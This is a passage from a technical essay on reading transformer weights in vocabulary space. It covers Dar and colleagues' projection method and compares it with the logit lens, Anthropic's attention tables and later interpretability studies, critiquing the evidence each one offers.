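In practice, people look at only the top few dozen of the 50,257 scores, so a good projection should keep most of the information in its largest entries. In the example, keeping only the largest entry of each vector leaves "car". The transpose then gives 2 × 1 = 2, which happens to be the true product, while the pseudo-inverse gives 1.64. If we keep the two entries that are largest in absolute value, the pseudo-inverse is exact again and the transpose gives 2.72 again.

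Dar and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on GPT-2's embedding matrix. They drew 300 random vectors from a normal distribution, computed the vocabulary scores for each pair, and cut both lists down to the top k entries. They then compared the product of the shortened lists with the true inner product. With k = 1,000, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse. (Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so 0.83 does not mean that the products came within 17% of the true values.)

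They also varied k, and tried feed-forward values and hidden states in place of the random vectors. In GPT-2 medium, the transpose did better for all three kinds of vector when k was between 10 and 500, though only slightly for hidden states. For much larger k the ranking reversed, which Dar and colleagues call curious. It has to reverse eventually, because the pseudo-inverse is exact by definition when k includes the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse beat the transpose at most values of k, but its results fluctuated as k changed, so Dar and colleagues recommend the transpose as more predictable.

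These tests support using the transpose to read short lists, but they multiply only two random vectors, two values or two hidden states. None of them multiplies a hidden state by a *key*, as the derivation does. The near-tie for hidden states suggests that the result could depend on the choice of vectors.

Earlier research had also found that language models' embedding matrices are not isotropic, meaning their word vectors do not cover all directions evenly. If they did, $EE^\top$ would be a multiple of the identity and the transpose would be a perfect right-inverse up to scale. Dar and colleagues acknowledge the finding but argue that GPT-2's matrix is isotropic enough for the transpose to be a reasonable compromise.

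They have a second argument that needs no inverse. They treat the hidden state as a sum of vectors that each represent a concept, roughly a list of words on one topic. A key is then a *concept detector* that responds when the hidden state contains something similar to it. To find out which words a key responds to, one can take its inner product with the embedding of every word, which gives the list of scores $E^\top k$.

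I find no sign that the choice between these arguments matters for GPT-2, but it would matter for a model with separate input and output tables.

The detector argument is based on feeding in word embeddings, so it requires the input table, while the right-inverse argument starts from hE, so it requires the output table.

### The assumption behind the algebra

The identity hk = (hE)(E′k) holds for any matrix E whose columns span the d dimensions, even one filled with random numbers, so it is not evidence that words are a good way to describe a key. How well words describe a key depends on whether hE is readable at the layer where the key acts, as the logit lens assumes.

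Dar explained his reasoning in a post for the site Towards Data Science in November 2022. Each layer usually changes the hidden state only slightly, so one can often skip the last few layers and get similar predictions. Dar writes that, by extension, one can treat every hidden state as if it were the last, which he calls "a key observation". If hidden states are readable through E, the vectors that add up to them may be readable too, a step he credits to Geva's group. He and his colleagues then asked whether all the remaining weights could be read this way.

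The post states that the work "relies heavily" on the two Geva papers and on Elhage and colleagues. Further down, it cites nostalgebraist as earlier work on the residual stream, and a footnote in the paper also credits nostalgebraist with the residual stream view. This arguably understates the logit lens's contribution, since the logit lens already treated a middle hidden state as if it were the last one.

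Dar had already worked with that kind of reading. Earlier in 2022, he and seven co-authors published *LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool for inspecting GPT-2. For any text the user enters, the tool projects the hidden state before and after each feed-forward layer into vocabulary scores, and lists the ten neurons that contribute most. On the input "This book is for", the high-scoring words in a 24-layer GPT-2 included "example" and "sale" up to layer 10. By layer 20, words for readers, such as "anyone" and "beginners", were near the top.

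LM-Debugger also projects weights. It projects every feed-forward value in advance and stores the top words in a search index, so users can look for neurons by topic without running the model. Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable neurons. When they switched both on, GPT-2's top continuations of "My wife is working as a" changed from "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress" to "software", "programmer" and "consultant". They cite nostalgebraist for interpreting hidden states and present their interpretation of feed-forward updates as a step further. However, the tool covers only the values, not keys or attention heads.

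The premise does not hold equally well everywhere. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails on some models, and the premise may have gaps even where the lens works. Elhage and colleagues report that the word vectors of their wider models mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions. They suggest that this leaves most dimensions free for layers to pass other information to each other. The projection gives every vector a list of top words, so a key that reads this other information also gets a list, which may be meaningless.

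### The same tables as Anthropic's, with a different justification

Dar's tables for attention heads look much like the ones Elhage and colleagues had built for one-layer models. With tied embeddings they are in fact the same. Elhage and colleagues write hidden states as columns and Dar and colleagues write them as rows, so each group's weight matrices are the transposes of the other's. It follows that

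$$W_{QK}^{\text{Dar}} = W_{QK}^{\text{Elhage}}, \qquad W_{VO}^{\text{Dar}} = \big(W_{OV}^{\text{Elhage}}\big)^\top$$

Substituting $W_E = E$ and $W_U = E^\top$ into Anthropic's tables gives

$$W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E = E^\top W_{QK} E, \qquad \big(W_U W_{OV} W_E\big)^\top = E^\top W_{VO} E$$

Ignoring LayerNorm, the QK tables are identical, and the VO table is Anthropic's OV table with rows and columns swapped. The match also depends on using the transpose, because with the pseudo-inverse Dar's tables would contain different numbers.

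The projection of feed-forward keys also has a precedent. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues multiply the feed-forward input weights of a one-layer model by the embedding matrix to see how much each token encourages or inhibits each neuron. With tied embeddings, this gives $E^\top k$ for every key $k$.

Dar and colleagues add a reason to use these tables at any depth. If we ignore position and LayerNorm, an entry in a one-layer model's QK table is the actual attention score between two words. Halfway up GPT-2, hidden states are no longer plain embeddings, so an entry gives the score that the head would compute if the two hidden states were the embeddings of those two words.

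For later layers, Elhage and colleagues need a separate table for each path through the earlier heads. Dar and colleagues use one table per head at every layer and assume that the hidden state is close enough to a mixture of word vectors for the table to be informative.

This could miss the match that an induction head makes. When a text repeats "Harry", the head has to find "Potter" by matching "Harry" against information that an earlier head wrote at the position of "Potter". If the earlier head wrote that information in roughly the direction of the embedding of "Harry", the single QK table can show the match. But the earlier head might have used another direction, which would keep the information separate from what the stream holds about "Potter" itself. Then the match would appear clearly only in Anthropic's table for the path through the earlier head.

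Dar and colleagues seem to have become more careful about how they describe their argument. They call it "a theoretical analysis" in early versions of the abstract and in the ACL Anthology's entry for the 2023 conference paper, but "a conceptual framework" in the latest preprint and in another record of the published paper. The newer phrase fits better because the algebra is exact only with a true right-inverse, which they then abandon, and because only experiments can establish whether the resulting word lists describe what the weights do.

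## What reading weights shows, compared with reading activations

### One neuron, read both ways

In the three-word model from the previous section, the columns of E are cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, −1). Suppose it has a feed-forward neuron with key (0, −1) and value (1, 0.5). The neuron's nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Projecting the two weight vectors gives these scores:

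| | cat | dog | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 0 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Value | 1 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

The neuron responds to "car" and promotes "dog", with "cat" close behind. These scores are the same for every input.

When the hidden state is (0, −2), its inner product with the key is 2, so the neuron adds 2 × (1, 0.5) and the hidden state becomes (2, −1). The logit lens scores for "cat", "dog" and "car" are 0, −1.2 and 2 before the neuron acts, and 2, 1 and 1 afterwards. The top token therefore changes from "car" to "cat". The score for "dog" rises the most, but it starts too low to overtake "cat". When the hidden state is (1, 0), the inner product is zero and the neuron adds nothing.

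From the weights alone, you can tell what the neuron can do, but not that "cat" would be the top token on the first input or that the neuron would be inactive on the second. The second run alone gives no sign that the neuron promotes animals. The lens readings from the first run show "cat" replacing "car", but a real layer has thousands of neurons, and you can't tell from the readings alone which of them made the change.

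Activations therefore show what the model holds on one input, including the combined effect of every layer so far, while weights show what a part of the model would do on any input, including rare ones that no test text contains. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), Elhelo and Geva argue that because an attention head can behave differently on different inputs, a thorough survey through activations might need the whole training corpus, which is often unavailable. The examples that activate a head most can also be misleading. Projecting a weight vector takes one multiplication by E, and Dar and colleagues point out that people can do this even with models too large for them to run.

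### Attention heads

Dar and colleagues projected the VO matrices of all 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium and examined the highest-scoring word pairs. They chose a few heads by hand and printed the top 50 pairs for each. A head in layer 21 links the beginning of a name to the full name, such as "Hug" to "Hughes". One in layer 20 completes stock phrases, such as "on" with "behalf" and "under" with "regime". One in layer 19 pairs a word's first letter with its ending, such as "G" with "vernment".

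"Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space" filters some of its lists of word pairs for attention heads, either by removing pairs of a word with itself or by keeping only words that occur in a set of film reviews. The lists show that some heads are readable, but not how many, and the film-review filter could hide odd word fragments.

Elhelo and Geva see two further problems with ranking pairs by raw score. Words with long embedding vectors tend to score high whatever the head does, and the top pairs may all come from a few input words. They instead looked for the input words whose vectors the VO matrix lengthens most relative to their original length, and listed the top outputs for those. In GPT-2 xl, an average of only 1% of the pairs found by either method were found by both.

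They gave such lists for all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which identified a pattern in 62% of them. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers, and 20–60% in the early and last ones. GPT-4o's answer on whether a pattern existed matched human judgement in 80% of cases. These results are much better evidence than hand-picked heads that word pairs are a reasonable way to describe VO matrices, at least past the early layers.

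Their other tests don't require anyone to judge whether a list is meaningful. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as countries and their capitals. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the head's top outputs for the first, usually the top 10. They computed these scores from the weights of six models, the largest being Llama-3.1 70B, and checked them against the heads' actual outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England".

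In one version of the check, they forced each head to attend only to the last token. Apart from bias terms, the two scores then differ only in the head's input, which is a plain embedding for one and a real hidden state for the other. This tests Dar's assumption that hidden states are close enough to word vectors for one table per head to be informative. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated above 0.7 for 16 of 19 relations. The correlation was 0.85 for capitals but 0.46 for matching products with companies. With normal attention, most correlations changed little, though the one for finding a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

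Elhelo and Geva also switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this cut accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero and left accuracy on unrelated tasks unchanged. Switching off randomly chosen heads only lowered accuracy on capitals to 95%. For comparatives such as "bigger", accuracy fell from 91% to 20%, but accuracy on unrelated tasks also fell from 92% to 63%, presumably because many of those heads serve several functions. The effects were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models, though for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both controls.

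None of this covers QK matrices, for which Dar and colleagues again give hand-picked examples. A single head may also be the wrong unit for analyzing these matrices. The interpretability company Goodfire used a method called VPD to split a model's weights into subcomponents. It found a pair of query and key subcomponents, spread over several heads, that seem to work together to attend to the previous token.

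### Feed-forward neurons

For feed-forward layers, Dar and colleagues printed a random sample of the key-value pairs whose top 100 words overlapped by at least 15%. About 5% of the pairs in GPT-2 medium met this threshold. The examples share topics such as months, media and organs, as expected after selecting for overlap. The 5% isn't an estimate of how many neurons are readable, because a neuron can be readable even when its key and value favour different words, as in the three-word example.

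Dar and his coauthors compared all matching keys and values with pairs drawn at random from the same layer. The matching pairs shared more top words, and the same was true of matching subheads in attention. A neuron's key and value are therefore related in vocabulary space, but this doesn't show that their top words describe what the neuron does on real text.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested that on newer models. Neurons in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 have two input vectors whose responses multiply, so neither alone determines how strongly a neuron fires. The team used the one that acts as a gate. As a baseline, they took the top 50 words of its projection, then the next 50, and so on. A language model wrote a description of each list, then wrote sentences that fitted the description and sentences that didn't. A list passed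 if the neuron fired more on the fitting sentences.

In Gemma-2-2B, only 10% of the lists passed, below the chance level of roughly 20%. In a second test, a language model had to pick which of five descriptions explained why a neuron had fired. It chose correctly 4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results are bad, but they come from just 20 neurons. They also include lists from further down the ranking, so they don't isolate the first list, the one Dar and colleagues would read.

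The team's own method, ROTATE, assumes that a neuron mixes several concepts. It searches for vectors close to the neuron's weights whose vocabulary scores are extreme for a few words and near zero for the rest. After finding one, it masks those words and searches again, for a total of 50 searches. In the same layers of Gemma, 46–47% of these vectors passed the first test, and the judge was right 55–60% of the time in the second. The best layer of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% on the first test.

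About 97% of the components' top words were outside the top 200 of the neuron's own list. Their median rank in that list was about 122,000 out of 256,000, roughly where an unrelated word would be. If the components are real, a short list of top words leaves out most of what a neuron does.

Avrahamy and colleagues also compared whole-neuron descriptions built from these components with a strong set based on activating texts. On texts that activated the neuron moderately, a judge preferred the component-based descriptions in 63–69% of comparisons. They suggest that methods based on the strongest activations describe a neuron's peak behaviour and miss much of the rest. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate weights from activations, because although ROTATE finds its components without running the model, the language model that described them also saw texts that activated them. The search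 is also much slower than plain projection, taking 3.8 hours on one H100 GPU for a single layer of Gemma.

One could instead train models whose weights are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied transformers trained to have few nonzero weights and found that, for 12–31% of individual weights, a single short description covered what the model used the weight for.

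### Do active weights match the hidden state?

Only one of Dar's interpretability experiments reads weights and activations together. Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 medium on 60 film reviews from the IMDB dataset. For each token and layer, they projected the hidden state and took its top 100 words. They also took the top 100 words of each of the m most active weight vectors in that layer, and computed

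$$R = \frac{\text{hidden state's top words that appear in at least one active vector's list}}{100}$$

Dar and his coauthors made this comparison separately for feed-forward keys, feed-forward values, and the value and output subheads of attention. The active weights overlapped more with the corresponding hidden state than with one drawn at random from the same runs. They conclude that active weights mirror the hidden states "at least to some extent". In a variant, weights from across the layers also matched the model's final hidden state better than they matched a random one.

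Some of this overlap is bound to occur. A key is active because it points in a similar direction to the hidden state, and vectors that point in similar directions have similar inner products with any fixed set of vectors. Active keys would therefore tend to share top entries with the hidden state even if E were a table of random numbers. Something similar holds for feed-forward values, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to their activity. Repeating the comparison with a random table would show how much of the overlap depends on the words.

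In another experiment, Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new, and projected the differences. Randomly sampled differences, or their negatives, often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This happened for feed-forward keys and for the query, key and value weights of attention. They call it curious that it did not happen for feed-forward values or attention outputs, the two groups that write to the residual stream.

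The way training computes updates may explain it. For one neuron with key k and value v, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k} = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = \sum_t m_t\, g_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the neuron's input hidden state at token t, $\delta_t$ is a number, $m_t$ is the neuron's coefficient, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The key therefore changes by a weighted sum of hidden states from film reviews, which E can often turn into words. The value changes by a sum of gradients from a new sentiment classifier, and there is no particular reason to expect those gradients to align with E. The attention weights split into the same two groups. If this is right, the readable differences mostly show that hidden states are readable, which the logit lens had already shown.

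### Comparing separately trained models

Two models trained from different random starting points may use unrelated directions for the same information. But if model B were just model A with its residual stream rotated by a matrix R, projection would cancel the rotation, as in the previous section:

$$v_B E_B = (v_A R)(R^\top E_A) = v_A E_A$$

Dar and colleagues used projection to compare pairs of BERT models (older Google models that fill in missing words) that differed only in their random seed. They correlated every projected vector in one model with every projected vector of the same type in the other, and averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers. They then used an algorithm to find the one-to-one matching of layers with the highest total correlation. For every type of weight, layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model. Without projection,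 the matching looked random. BERT has a nonlinear step before its output table, so the method worked somewhat beyond the case that the derivation covers.

This is probably the strongest of the paper's results, since nobody had to choose examples or judge word lists. But a single shared pattern may explain it. Suppose all projected vectors contain some amount of one pattern, such as a preference for common words, and the amount varies from layer to layer in the same way in both models. The average correlation between two layers is then roughly the product of their amounts. The total correlation is highest when the two models' layers are paired in order of their amounts, which matches every layer to its correct counterpart even if the vectors have nothing else in common.

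If vocabulary space is shared, it should also be possible to pass hidden states from one model to another. Dar and colleagues took hidden states from GPT-2 medium, multiplied them by $E_A E_B^+$ (into vocabulary scores and back out through the smaller model's pseudo-inverse), and fed them to the three fine-tuned layers of the sentiment classifier, without training anything to connect the two models. With three of 11 random seeds, the classifier reached about 70% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), but only on hidden states from GPT-2 medium's top layers. With the other eight, it did not clearly beat guessing. The logit lens also works best on hidden states near the output, so the successes add little support for reading weights.

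### What vocabulary scores leave out

Ignoring LayerNorm seems to matter least. Its learned adjustment rescales each coordinate separately, so Dar and colleagues aren't quite right that normalisation changes only a vector's magnitude, but one can multiply that adjustment into the weights before projecting. Geva's comparison on GPT-2 also suggests that skipping LayerNorm changes individual words more than themes.

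VO matrices can also be analyzed in models with separate input and output embedding tables. Elhelo and Geva use the input table on the reading side and the output table on the writing side, as in Anthropic's original formula, and their Llama and Pythia results come from such models. It is less clear which table to use for feed-forward keys. Avrahamy and colleagues read Llama's gate vectors through the output table, so they chose middle-to-late layers, where hidden states match that table best.

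Projection has more trouble with information that doesn't take the form of words. For example, Avrahamy and colleagues write that it can miss features that track position and mechanisms that regulate the model's confidence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, says the main limitation of projection is the assumption that intermediate states share the output vocabulary's space.

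*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) argues that such content is the norm for attention. Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 small, projected what each attention layer writes, and measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees in all 12 layers. Oskin infers that attention works in directions the output table discards, but the measurement doesn't establish this. An angle near 90 degrees means only that the layer isn't favouring the words the model ends up predicting. A layer that wrote "Mars" on the way to the answer "red" could have such an angle and still be readable.

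His second experiment is more convincing. He rotated the vectors that attention averages 10 degrees towards the final prediction, and this did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own vector, so nothing was averaged, the two rotations did about equal damage. The information that heads mix does seem to be kept separate from the next-word prediction, whether or not it is readable as words.

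Even where words are the right description, one word can have several senses. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) split each word's entry in the output table into a sum of features shared with other words, so that the score of "bug" divides into parts related to insects and parts related to software. In Qwen3.5-2B, eight features per sense identified the intended sense of a word in new sentences with 90% accuracy, compared with 96% using the full vector. They apply this to hidden states, but it should also work for a neuron's static scores, since those are also inner products with the output table. However, the split loses information. When they rebuilt the output table of one Gemma-4 model from its features, the top word stayed the same in only 33% of cases.

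The remaining gap is that projection leaves out everything other layers do with a vector. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add these effects for the features of sparse autoencoders, which have keys and values just as neurons do. For a value v, written as a column, they compute

$$W_U\,(I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_1)\,v = W_U v + \sum_i W_U J_i v + \dots$$

where each J is the derivative of one later attention or feed-forward block. The first term on the right is the plain projection. The others follow the vector through one or more later blocks. For keys, they work backwards through the earlier layers to the input.

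They tested the top 25 words from each method. The input score is the share of a feature's strongest activating tokens that are among those words. The output score is the share of the 25 words that rise most when they amplify the feature.

| Model | Input score, plain key | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, plain value | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
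| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The plain projection of keys, which Dar added to Geva's method, does very badly here, especially outside GPT-2. The numbers are for autoencoder features, so they don't carry over directly to the model's own neurons. Some of the improvement may not come from the other layers, because for keys Query Lens also changes how it compares the result with the word embeddings. The gains on the output side are modest, and most of the words that a feature promotes are still missing from the list.

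Query Lens also has to run the model, because the derivatives depend on the input. Lee and colleagues use about 33,000 tokens of text and report that the choice of text makes little difference to the word lists. A study by He and colleagues found a much larger effect for the Jacobian lens, which averages similar derivatives. In Ministral-3-8B, lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text disagreed about the top word for every prompt at one layer, while refitting in the same language changed the top word for at most 10% of prompts. Dar's projection doesn't depend on a choice of text, since it uses none beyond the model's training data.
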